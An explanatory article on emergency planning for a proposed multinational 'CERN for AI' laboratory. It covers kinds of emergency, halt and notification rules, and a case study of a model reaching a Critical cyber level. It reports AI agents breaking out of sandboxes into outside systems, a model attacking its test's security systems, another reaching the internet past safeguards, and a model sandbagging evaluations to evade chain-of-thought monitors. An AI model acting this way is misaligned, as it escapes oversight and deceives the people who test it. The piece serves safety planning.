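# Emergency protocols for an international AI laboratory

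## What an international AI laboratory is and what counts as an emergency in it

An international AI laboratory is a research facility that develops or tests advanced AI and that several states own or govern together. None is in operation. Policy institutes and researchers have published plans for one, many of them under the name "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The closest any states have come is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. It is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

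An international AI laboratory would handle, or try to handle, some of the most capable AI systems in the world. If something went wrong, its staff would have to notice, stop the problem from spreading and tell someone. Whom to tell would be less obvious than in a company, because the laboratory would answer to several governments at once, and some of them might distrust each other.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

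European governments founded CERN in 1954 to pool money for machines that no single country could pay for. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) credits the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with first publicly suggesting an AI counterpart, at a summit in Geneva in 2017. People have since used the phrase "CERN for AI" for projects that have little in common. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, invoked CERN in 2025 when she announced very large data centres, and a Commission spokeswoman then called the reference symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) counted five different concepts and found no consistent opinion on form, function or purpose. The main difference for emergency planning is who would hold the most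 dangerous models, and three meanings of the phrase are enough to capture it.

An open research centre would be the version closest to CERN. CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, has campaigned for one since 2018, and its *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned and operated infrastructure. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, describes a version devoted to safety research. It would need its own data centres, but it would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on companies for access to them. Chatham House also reports a concern that proper testing may require a copy of a company's model, which could spread before anyone has tested it adequately. The most dangerous thing in such a centre might therefore belong to a company, which would presumably expect to be told first in an emergency.

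A joint developer would build frontier models, the most capable of their day, in competition with companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues for a partnership of "bridge powers", roughly the capable states other than the United States and China. *Building CERN for AI* (Centre for Future Generations) describes a European version and estimates that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years.

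EFAI falls somewhere between the open centre and the joint developer. Telecompaper describes it as a laboratory for frontier models that should reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, its founders want to work on models of the physical world, simulation and tools for scientific research, and aspire to open science. The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, only part of it in cash. The seven states are also considering providing 100 million hours of processor time a year, enough to keep about 11,400 processors running around the clock. That is a small fraction of what the Centre for Future Generations thinks a serious competitor needs.

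The law would forbid anyone from competing with a sole licensed developer. The clearest version is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which would make it illegal for anyone except one international body to train models above a set amount of computing power. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do. The draft treaty in *An international project to develop AGI*, a tentative note from the research organisation Forethought, is a little looser. It would let member states train very large models, but only with the project's approval and under its oversight. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Brundage proposes merging the existing frontier efforts into a single project.

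Some people who worry about AI risk think building an international laboratory would be a mistake. The essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the politically realistic version, a new laboratory trying to catch up, would probably do little for safety, while the versions that would help, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. It proposes instead a treaty with red lines, followed by an inspectorate. That may be a better use of political effort, but a laboratory that trails the companies would still need an emergency plan. It would have an advantage over a sole developer in writing one, because it could learn from companies that had already encountered most dangerous abilities.

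### Weights, training runs and tests

Current AI models consist mostly of a huge set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers. Computers run the model on data, measure how far its output is from what the developer wants, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. Anyone who has the weights can run or copy the model. Some companies give their weights away. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, a report on a CERN physics model unrelated to EFAI, explains that users can run these "open-weight" models on their own hardware. Other developers keep their weights secret, but a thief could copy the files and leave the originals in place. EFAI's founders have not decided whether it will publish its models, or under what licences.

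A training run is one such job from start to finish. Researchers measure its size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. According to the same paper, another ten-thousandfold increase is possible by 2030. A run of that size would need tens of millions of top-end chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants supply. Forethought's draft treaty would require approval for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times the GPT-4 figure. The size of these runs helps with safety because nobody can start one by accident or hide it easily, and the people in charge of the power and the chips can stop it.

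During a training run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Staff can return to an earlier checkpoint if something goes wrong, and they can test a checkpoint while the run continues. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network. The result is most useful if the laboratory has already set a capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Success at the task shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time.

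Many of these tests now involve agents, which are AI systems that use software tools over many steps to complete a task. For example, an agent might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. To test whether an agent can attack computers, testers let it attack some in an isolated environment, often called a sandbox, whose machines have no outside connections or only a few limited and guarded ones. This isolation is a safeguard, but it can have flaws.

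### Four kinds of emergency

A capability jump is a rise in dangerous ability between two evaluations that is larger than the laboratory designed its safeguards to handle. Suppose the March checkpoint cannot find serious flaws in banking software and the April checkpoint finds dozens. Nobody has done anything wrong or come to harm, but the laboratory now has a model that is too dangerous for its locks, staff rules and perhaps its sandbox, and the training run is still going.

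Loss of control is a state in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For example, an agent might install copies of itself on thousands of computers around the world faster than anyone could find and delete them. A control incident, which has a lower threshold, is an event in which an agent significantly breaches its task limits or human oversight without being told to. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

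Misuse is deliberate harmful use of a model by a user, an employee or a member state. A company's misuse team mostly monitors customers. A joint laboratory would also have to consider misuse by the member states that own it. For example, one state might use its share of access to plan an attack on another's power grid, and the list of governments to notify would then include the one planning the attack.

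Theft of weights is the copying of a model's weights out of the laboratory without permission. The thief could be a foreign intelligence service or an employee with a storage device. Theft should be treated separately from misuse because it undermines every other safeguard. A laboratory can monitor how people use a model on its own machines and close their accounts, but it can't do either for a copy in someone else's data centre. Whoever holds that copy can also train it further to remove its safety training.

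The list has some support in the literature. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats failure to control AI and misuse by malicious actors as separate sources of catastrophe. It adds authoritarian lock-in and war between great powers. A laboratory might help to cause these but could hardly handle them with an emergency procedure. Forethought's draft treaty calls a model "safe" if developers have tested it extensively to minimise the risk of loss of control and if it cannot help rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and "secure" if even a state could not steal it by cyberattack. Neither definition includes a sudden rise in ability, although it makes each of the other three events worse.

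One kind of emergency can turn into another. A thief steals weights to misuse them, and an agent that sends its own weights to an outside server causes something close to a theft, though no person took them. Asking who acted helps tell the kinds apart. The AI system acts in a loss of control, a person with access to it in misuse, a person who took it in a theft, and nobody in a capability jump.

### From near miss to emergency

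Most faults in a laboratory are minor, and staff would soon ignore a procedure that treated every one as a catastrophe. An incident is an event in which a safeguard fails or proves too weak, or in which a person or an AI system oversteps a serious limit. A near miss is an event that did no serious harm but revealed a failure that could have. An emergency is an incident that threatens serious harm so soon that the laboratory must leave its normal routine and act at once.

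If someone leaves a network connection open in a sandbox, the result can be a near miss, a control incident or an emergency. It is a near miss if a technician finds and closes the connection before the agent under test uses it. It is a control incident if the agent uses the connection to read files on an outside computer, and an emergency if the agent is copying itself from machine to machine. The usual argument for studying near misses is that they reveal the weakness behind more serious events while it is still easy to fix.

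Emergency managers divide their work into preparation, detection, response and recovery. During preparation, before any incident, the laboratory decides who may halt a training run at night, rehearses halting one, and sets triggers, which are observations chosen in advance that oblige someone to act or to notify. Triggers are set in advance so that the decision isn't left to someone who is tired and has reasons to hope for the best. Detection includes both receiving a signal and understanding what it means. Response begins with containment, which stops an incident from spreading before its cause is removed. The laboratory then removes the cause and makes a notification, which is a formal report to an authority, another state or the people affected. Recovery is the return to normal work, with an investigation and, ideally, changes to the safeguards that failed.

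### Three intervals

Speed is one of the few ways to compare an AI laboratory with a nuclear plant or a disease outbreak. It can mostly be measured by three intervals: from occurrence to detection, from detection to containment, and from detection to notification.

Suppose a model in training acquires a dangerous skill on 1 May. Evaluators discover it on 21 May, staff halt the run and lock away the checkpoints on 22 May, and the laboratory informs its member states on 24 May. Detection took twenty days, containment one day and notification three. The containment and notification times both start at detection because neither step should have to wait for the other. If containment is failing, for example, neighbours may need a warning before it is complete.

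For a capability jump, the length of the first interval, from the jump to its detection, depends on the laboratory's testing schedule. If staff test a checkpoint every 30 days and the tests take 10 days, a skill that appears just after one checkpoint can go unnoticed for 40 days. If skills are equally likely to appear on any day, the average wait is 25 days (half of 30, plus 10), provided the tests catch the skill at all. Testing more often shortens the wait, and pausing the run until the results are in keeps the model from growing more capable in the meantime.

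The start and end points differ from one kind of emergency to another:

| Emergency | Occurrence | Likely means of detection | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | A model in training gains the ability | An evaluation | Staff halt the run and restrict access to the checkpoint |
| Loss of control | An agent escapes its limits | Logs of its actions, or a complaint from outside | Staff or outsiders shut down every running copy |
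| Misuse | Someone begins to use the model for harm | Monitoring of use, or a victim's report | The laboratory cuts off access |
| Theft of weights | A copy leaves the laboratory's machines | Records of data traffic, or the copy's appearance elsewhere | Recovery or destruction of every copy, if that is possible |

A theft may never be fully contained after it is detected, because nobody can be sure of having found every copy. Loss of control poses nearly the same problem by definition. In both emergencies, the outcome depends almost entirely on preparation and on detecting the event in its first minutes.

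The date of detection also depends on how detection is defined. Here it means the moment when a responsible person recognises the event, so if an automatic alarm sits unread in a log for a week, that week counts towards the delay in detection. This definition lets an organisation make its notification look prompt by claiming it recognised the event later than it did. Only an outside investigator with access to the logs could check, and it is unclear who would have a right to that access in an international laboratory. CERN's founding convention gives it the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, which Chatham House counts as a strength because they shelter it from political pressure. An AI laboratory with the same status might not be bound by national rules on reporting incidents, so it might have no duty to report them unless its founders write one into the treaty.

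## What published plans for a joint laboratory say about emergencies

Most plans for a joint laboratory concentrate on membership, money and votes. Four also cover emergencies, some in much more detail than others. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes banning advanced AI everywhere except in one facility, but has only a few sentences on when to abort training. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the draft treaty with the 10²⁷ FLOP limit, by the philosopher William MacAskill. The treaty's safeguards mostly protect the members from one another, and from the United States in particular. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detail. It describes a project that the US government would run alone, so a joint laboratory could copy its rules for staff more easily than its rules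 for leaders.

The fourth plan, *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. According to a summary on the trade-news site PYMNTS, the paper looks to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, for precedents on operating rules and decision-making. It also examines how the laboratory would identify and respond to global security threats. The summary doesn't give specific measures, such as who could order a stop or whom the laboratory would tell.

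### Who would notice

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes constant oversight of models during training, because a model's abilities might improve rapidly before the run ends, making a check of the finished model too late. It does not assign this job to anyone. Its measures against spies and disloyal staff include background checks and monitoring of employees' lives outside work. Scientists would also work in separate compartments, and the paper cites the Biosafety Level 4 laboratory in Wuhan, where researchers work in independent groups. Compartments limit what one person can steal, but they could also delay detection of a problem, because each group might see only part of a warning sign.

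Under Forethought's treaty, one or more companies would do the development work under contract, so their employees would probably notice problems first. No clause requires them to report what they notice. The treaty leaves such matters to a responsible scaling policy, a document that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. Members holding two-thirds of the votes would have to approve the policy.

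Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical staff to report on a model at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever its effective compute had grown by a set factor or it showed an ability on a fixed list. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework set the factor for new tests at two, while Anthropic used four and Google DeepMind used six. A tenfold increase in effective compute would trigger three rounds of tests with a factor of two, but only one with a factor of four or six.

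She would set the level for reporting an ability well below the level for halting work. That gives leaders some time to prepare, unless the model's ability jumps past both levels between two tests.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who estimate risk from the people who manage it, because a manager who wants to continue development has a reason to estimate the risk as low. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council, mainly about hazardous chemicals, recommended a clear distinction between the two jobs but not separate staffs, because the two groups might then communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify a separate team anyway, with frequent meetings to keep it informed. At each stage of a model's development, the team would estimate the probability of loss of control and of abilities that enable severe misuse. She concedes that there is no established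 method for this, so the estimates would be rough. The team could still be useful because its members would not be responsible for keeping training on schedule.

### Who could stop the work

In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, even a junior member of the technical staff could halt a training run. One of her precedents is Toyota, where any production worker can pull a cord to stop the line.

The employee would only have to tell a senior colleague on duty, who must carry out the halt. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. She suggests, as an illustration, that the employee might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, it would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer halts would need approval from more senior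 people, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis, but only through the colleague on duty, because the data centre would have no outside connection for a remote switch.

This arrangement makes every halt depend on one person. A joint laboratory could reduce the risk by keeping two people from different member states on duty, either of whom could act alone.

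Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that an insider could use the right to halt work for sabotage. As an alternative, she suggests letting staff request a halt and having an oversight team review the request quickly. She considers it more cautious to let staff halt work immediately, because some researchers think an AI system might improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. Requiring senior approval after the first hour of a halt would limit the damage a saboteur could do.

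If MAGIC could not prove its existing models safe, it would stop building more capable ones until there was new evidence or a breakthrough. The proposal does not name an officer or committee with the power to order the halt.

Forethought proposes giving the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches for the project's data centres. The switches are meant to prevent the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds, though they could also help in an accident. The plan leaves open whether one leader could use a switch alone and whether it would stop every data centre or only some.

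The draft treaty does not include the switches, and its voting rules would produce a different result. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision. Major decisions, which include deploying a model and releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes, but halting a training run is not on the treaty's list of them. Unless the scaling policy provided otherwise, the United States could therefore order a halt alone or block one that the other eight founders wanted.

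The plan would also encrypt the weights, if that proves technically feasible, and give each founder a part. At least six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock the weights. This would be good protection against theft by one founder, but it would do much less about a model that is already running, because a model needs unlocked weights to run.

### How many members should have to agree

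Suppose a laboratory has ten member states, and each reviews the evidence every month and decides whether to call for a stop. When there is no danger, each member raises a false alarm 2% of the time. When there is a real danger, each misses it 30% of the time. Suppose also that the members err independently of one another.

If any one of the ten members may stop work, the probability that a harmless month passes without a stop is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so false stops occur in about 18% of harmless months. The probability that all ten miss a real danger is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If six must agree, false stops fall to roughly one in 80 million harmless months, but the members miss about 15% of real dangers. Under a two-thirds rule, which requires seven members, they miss about 35%, compared with 30% if a single member decides for everyone.

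The members probably would not err independently, since most of them would rely on the same tests. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may deliberately underperform in a test, which would mislead every member at once. Suppose one real danger in five leaves no trace in the shared results, and each member misses 12.5% of the others. Each member still misses 30% overall (20% plus 12.5% of the remaining 80%), but the voting rule now makes very little difference:

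| Members who must agree to a stop | False stops, independent errors | Missed dangers, independent errors | Missed dangers, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.0006% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.16% | 20.0% |
| 6 | almost 0% | 15% | 20.4% |
| 7 | almost 0% | 35% | 22.2% |

The laboratory would gain more from having two or three members run their own evaluations, with their own staff and methods, than from adding more votes, because extra votes can't reveal a danger that the tests fail to show.

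Shared errors affect false alarms too. If half of each member's false alarms come from a faulty test that misleads everyone, false stops fall from 18% to about 11% under the one-member rule and rise from almost nothing to 1% under the six-member rule.

Governments may also have reasons to vote against their own evidence. A member with a rival national programme might raise an alarm to slow the laboratory down, and one that fears being overtaken by an outside country might dismiss a real danger. Even a sincere government can act on weak grounds. In 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its Mythos model. The reason it gave proved overstated, and the United States lifted the order on 1 July, according to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University that argues for a multinational partnership. The order did not involve a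 vote, but it shows that one government can shut out users everywhere else.

The best rule depends on how much harm a false stop does. With monthly reviews and independent errors, the one-member rule would cause about two false stops a year. Suppose one review in a hundred involves a real danger. The one-member rule is then better than the six-member rule if missing a danger does more than about 120 times as much harm as a false stop. If a false stop loses a day of training, an agent loose on the internet would easily do that much more harm.

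The calculation changes if a false stop can last for months. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority of the board to resume training. Her board consists of technical experts, but if ten member states held the seats and seven had to agree, any four could keep the work suspended indefinitely. One compromise would let any member stop work for two days and require three members to extend the stop. If members erred independently, they would wrongly extend the stop in about one harmless review in a thousand and fail to extend it in about 0.16% of real dangers. However, work would resume by default when the evidence was unclear, which her supermajority rule is meant to prevent.

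### Whom the laboratory would tell

Hastings-Woodhouse would send reports of dangerous abilities to the board, selected officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and the risk-monitoring team. For urgent reports she would adapt CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to warn the president and other senior officials of threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In the version she describes, from 1979, a central operator sent each message to all its recipients at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department still runs drills that aim for delivery in under ten minutes. In a joint laboratory, simultaneous delivery would also prevent members from complaining that another member had heard first.

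She also wants a separate channel for staff who think the project is becoming dangerous but have no single alarming result to report. An employee could stay anonymous and have someone else present the case to a panel, which would have to try to resolve the disagreement.

Everyone who receives these reports is American. Her plan mentions foreign governments mainly in a list of five crises: a long halt because of catastrophic risk, a threat of war over the project, the arrival of AGI in China, theft of the weights by a powerful state, and an attempt by insiders to seize power. She wants response plans about as detailed as the one the United States kept for nuclear war, but so far she mostly assigns the work of writing them.

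The most concrete entry is for a long halt. The United States would tell China that it had stopped, ideally provide verifiable evidence of the abilities that caused concern, and begin work on a non-proliferation treaty. If model weights were stolen, it would turn to crisis diplomacy with whoever held them. An attempted takeover by insiders might require a shutdown or military intervention. The list does not include an agent that has already escaped, though technical teams would have to write an emergency plan for each model before it was used internally. A joint laboratory would have to rethink the entries on theft and war, because the state responsible for either might have a seat on its board.

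Neither MAGIC nor Forethought's treaty identifies anyone to notify in an emergency. MAGIC would also vet research thoroughly before sharing it, even with researchers from signatory countries. This vetting makes sense because a technique for making small models safer might also make large ones more capable, but it could delay a warning unless the rules exempted emergencies.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, an older CIGI paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, would permit very high-risk AI only in a joint laboratory and would set up a council, a commission and an agency alongside it. One of these bodies could receive warnings from the laboratory and pass them on to states that do not belong to it.

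### Whether a single laboratory would be safer

Supporters of a single laboratory argue that it would be easier to supervise and would face no competitors. MAGIC argues that authorities can abort dangerous training only if they can monitor all of it, which requires putting it in one place and banning it elsewhere. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise development, but points out that a sole project could enforce one set of thresholds for stopping. A company with competitors, by contrast, may lower its safeguards because a less cautious rival is ahead. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable if AI began to improve very quickly.

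These arguments are good ones for a monopoly but weaker for a single site. Forethought's project would have a near-monopoly but would spread its data centres across several countries, with half the computing power in the United States. Even MAGIC allows for a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, though with somewhat less security and control.

If a sole laboratory's evaluators shared a blind spot, no other developer would be in a position to discover the danger. AMC Insights reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic re-examined its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations from environments that should have been sealed. A sole laboratory would have no other developer's accidents to prompt such a review, so it would need outside inspectors with enough skill and access to uncover failures like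 these.

Whether a single laboratory would reduce the risk of theft depends on how attackers respond. If ten laboratories each have a 1% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is nearly 10%. A single laboratory would be safer if its own risk were below that. It could afford better protection than any of the ten, but every hostile intelligence service would concentrate on it. Forethought adds that an international project would involve more actors than a purely American one, which could make its secrets harder to keep.

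Forethought also worries that bureaucracy might lead to incompetent decisions and even to an AI takeover. This is a serious objection to any plan that requires a vote before a halt. It has less force against Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure, in which the halt comes first and the committee meets afterwards. Some decisions would still have to wait for a committee. For example, if an agent copied itself to a data centre in a country outside the project, someone with authority to speak for all the members would have to ask that country for help.

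Concentrated power is harder to deal with because some remedies would hinder the response to an emergency. Whoever can halt a sole laboratory and lock the others out controls the most capable AI in the world. Splitting the weights among the founders makes such a takeover more difficult, but investigators might then need six governments to agree before they could examine a dangerous model. A kill switch that any founder can use protects the others against the host country, but it also lets one founder threaten to shut everything down unless it gets what it wants on an unrelated issue.

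Finally, a monopoly may never come about. MAGIC sets aside the question of its political feasibility. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, considers a CERN for AI unlikely to work in practice and prefers a body like the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate science. Others would prefer an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two main rivals to back one laboratory together, but they accept that coordination would remain difficult. MacAskill does not currently intend to take his plan further, but he set it out partly in case an event suddenly changes the political mood. Governments that founded a laboratory then would have little time to write emergency rules, which is a reason to draft them earlier.

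EFAI and the partnership of bridge powers that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes are among the laboratories that seem most achievable, but both would have competitors. If either halted a training run, American and Chinese developers could continue, and its members would feel much the same pressure to resume early as a company does.

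## How OpenAI identified a dangerous level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced something very like a capability jump in August 2026, when its tests suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might be able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The company published the threshold it used, the dates of its decisions and some of its test results, so a joint laboratory could learn a good deal from the case.

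### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI first published in 2023, contains the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The current version has two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

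A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks (zero-day exploits). It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. Six months later, a few days of tests on Astra showed large advances in programming and hacking. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

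The words "cannot rule out" mean that OpenAI promised to act once tests fail to show that a model is safe, without waiting for tests to prove that it is dangerous. This approach produces more false alarms, but the developer doesn't have to keep a dangerous model under weak safeguards while its staff collect proof.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary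 and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Some of these controls were also a response to the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the break-in. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor,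 GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI released Astra in early September, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its strongest cyber functions. It planned to extend this access to more network defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for an attack and block it.

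OpenAI was quick to notify the public, taking about a day. The interval from occurrence to detection is unknown because OpenAI did not say in either announcement when it had last tested an earlier checkpoint. Astra might have had its new abilities for days or months.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold describes a harm, and the developer has to turn that description into tests. This is difficult because the Critical threshold includes the words "many" and "hardened", which a benchmark can't define. OpenAI therefore combined automated tests with the judgement of experts who watched the model attack real software.

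The developer then chooses when to test. *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, calls for tests during development, before deployment and after deployment. Testing checkpoints during development matters most for a threshold like Critical, because it applies before release.

At each checkpoint, testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. They give it good tools and plenty of time, and they turn off safeguards that would make it refuse, because a model that declines to write an attack may still be able to write one. OpenAI's published cyber scores for Astra come from the less restricted version for network defenders. For the same reason, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some of their safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each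 Other’s AI Models*.

The developer also needs a warning level below the threshold, like the reporting level that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. OpenAI's High level partly serves as a warning level for Critical. In late 2025 the company also began to plan as though every new model might reach High, as it explained in *Strengthening cyber resilience*.

Finally, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders.

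### How far below the threshold to put the warning

The right warning level depends on how fast the model improves and how often the laboratory tests it. According to Dawn, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimated that AI's ability to complete tasks on its own was doubling roughly every four months. Suppose that a model's ability at a dangerous task also doubles every 120 days. It then grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 30/120, or 1.19, over 30 days and by a factor of 2 to the power of 180/120, or 2.8, over 180 days.

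The warning level should be low enough that a model scoring just under it in one test will still be under the threshold at the next. This means it can be no higher than the threshold divided by the factor by which scores grow between tests. For example, if the threshold is an attack that would take a skilled person 40 hours, a laboratory that tests monthly can set its warning level at 34 hours, but one that tests twice a year must set it at 14 hours.

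| Days between tests | Growth if ability doubles every 120 days | Highest warning level | Growth if ability doubles every 60 days | Highest warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.19 times | 84% of threshold | 1.41 times | 71% of threshold |
| 90 | 1.68 times | 59% | 2.83 times | 35% |
| 180 | 2.83 times | 35% | 8 times | 13% |

These figures account only for the wait between tests. If the tests take 10 days, staff need another 20 to strengthen the safeguards, and training continues throughout, a laboratory that tests monthly needs a margin of 60 days. Its warning level then falls from 84% to 71% of the threshold. The laboratory could keep the 84% level if it paused training as soon as the model reached that level.

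An alarm set at 13% of the threshold will go off for many models that are nowhere near dangerous, and staff may start to treat it as a formality. Frequent tests seem better than a very early alarm, at least while tests are cheap compared with training.

The calculation also assumes that scores grow smoothly, which they don't always do. OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on one set of hacking exercises between August and November 2025, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. A developer that set a warning level of 50% and tested only in those two months would have found its models already at 76%. Percentages can exaggerate a jump in capability, because many exercises of similar difficulty may become solvable at about the same time, but a threshold based on the same percentages would have the same problem.

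### How many attempts a test needs

Even a well-timed test can miss an ability that the model shows only sometimes. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, the chance that it fails every time is 35% over ten attempts (0.9¹⁰) and 4% over thirty (0.9³⁰).

Detection takes longer when tests miss the skill. In the earlier example of monthly tests that take 10 days, the average wait was 25 days. If each test misses the skill 35% of the time, the average rises to about 41 days. With thirty attempts per test, it is about 26 days. The last two figures assume that the model's success rate stays at 10%. The rate would probably rise as training continued, which would shorten the wait but also make the model more dangerous before the skill was detected.

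Thirty attempts are far too few to detect rarer successes. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 74% chance of failing all thirty, and testers would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If failed attempts do not alert the victim, a 1% success rate might be enough for an attacker, because a computer can make thousands of attempts for little money.

More attempts help only if they are reasonably independent. If the testers have given the model a broken tool, it will fail all three hundred attempts just as it would fail ten, which is another reason to have a second team run its own tests.

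### Why scores mislead

A model's score can vary greatly with the success rate the tester requires. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for an 80% rate. The upper end of the range for the 50% estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from too little data.

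A company that wants to rely on the model would use the 27-minute figure. The longer figure is a better guide for a danger threshold, because an attacker who succeeds half the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. If the rules don't specify the success rate in advance, a developer that wants to continue could choose the more favorable figure.

Evaluation scores can be too high if the model has seen the answers. They can also be too low if it recognises a test and holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found signs that sandbagging could become a serious problem. Its *Safety overview* for Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in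 evaluations undetected.

This does not cast much doubt on the Critical label, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a hardened browser. Low scores and good behaviour deserve more suspicion, because a model can fake both. OpenAI set traps for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in simulated hacking tests, where the model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but a model that recognised the traps would also have avoided them. Even if Astra did not recognise them, no attempts in, for example, 100 tests would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

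OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet. The same month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

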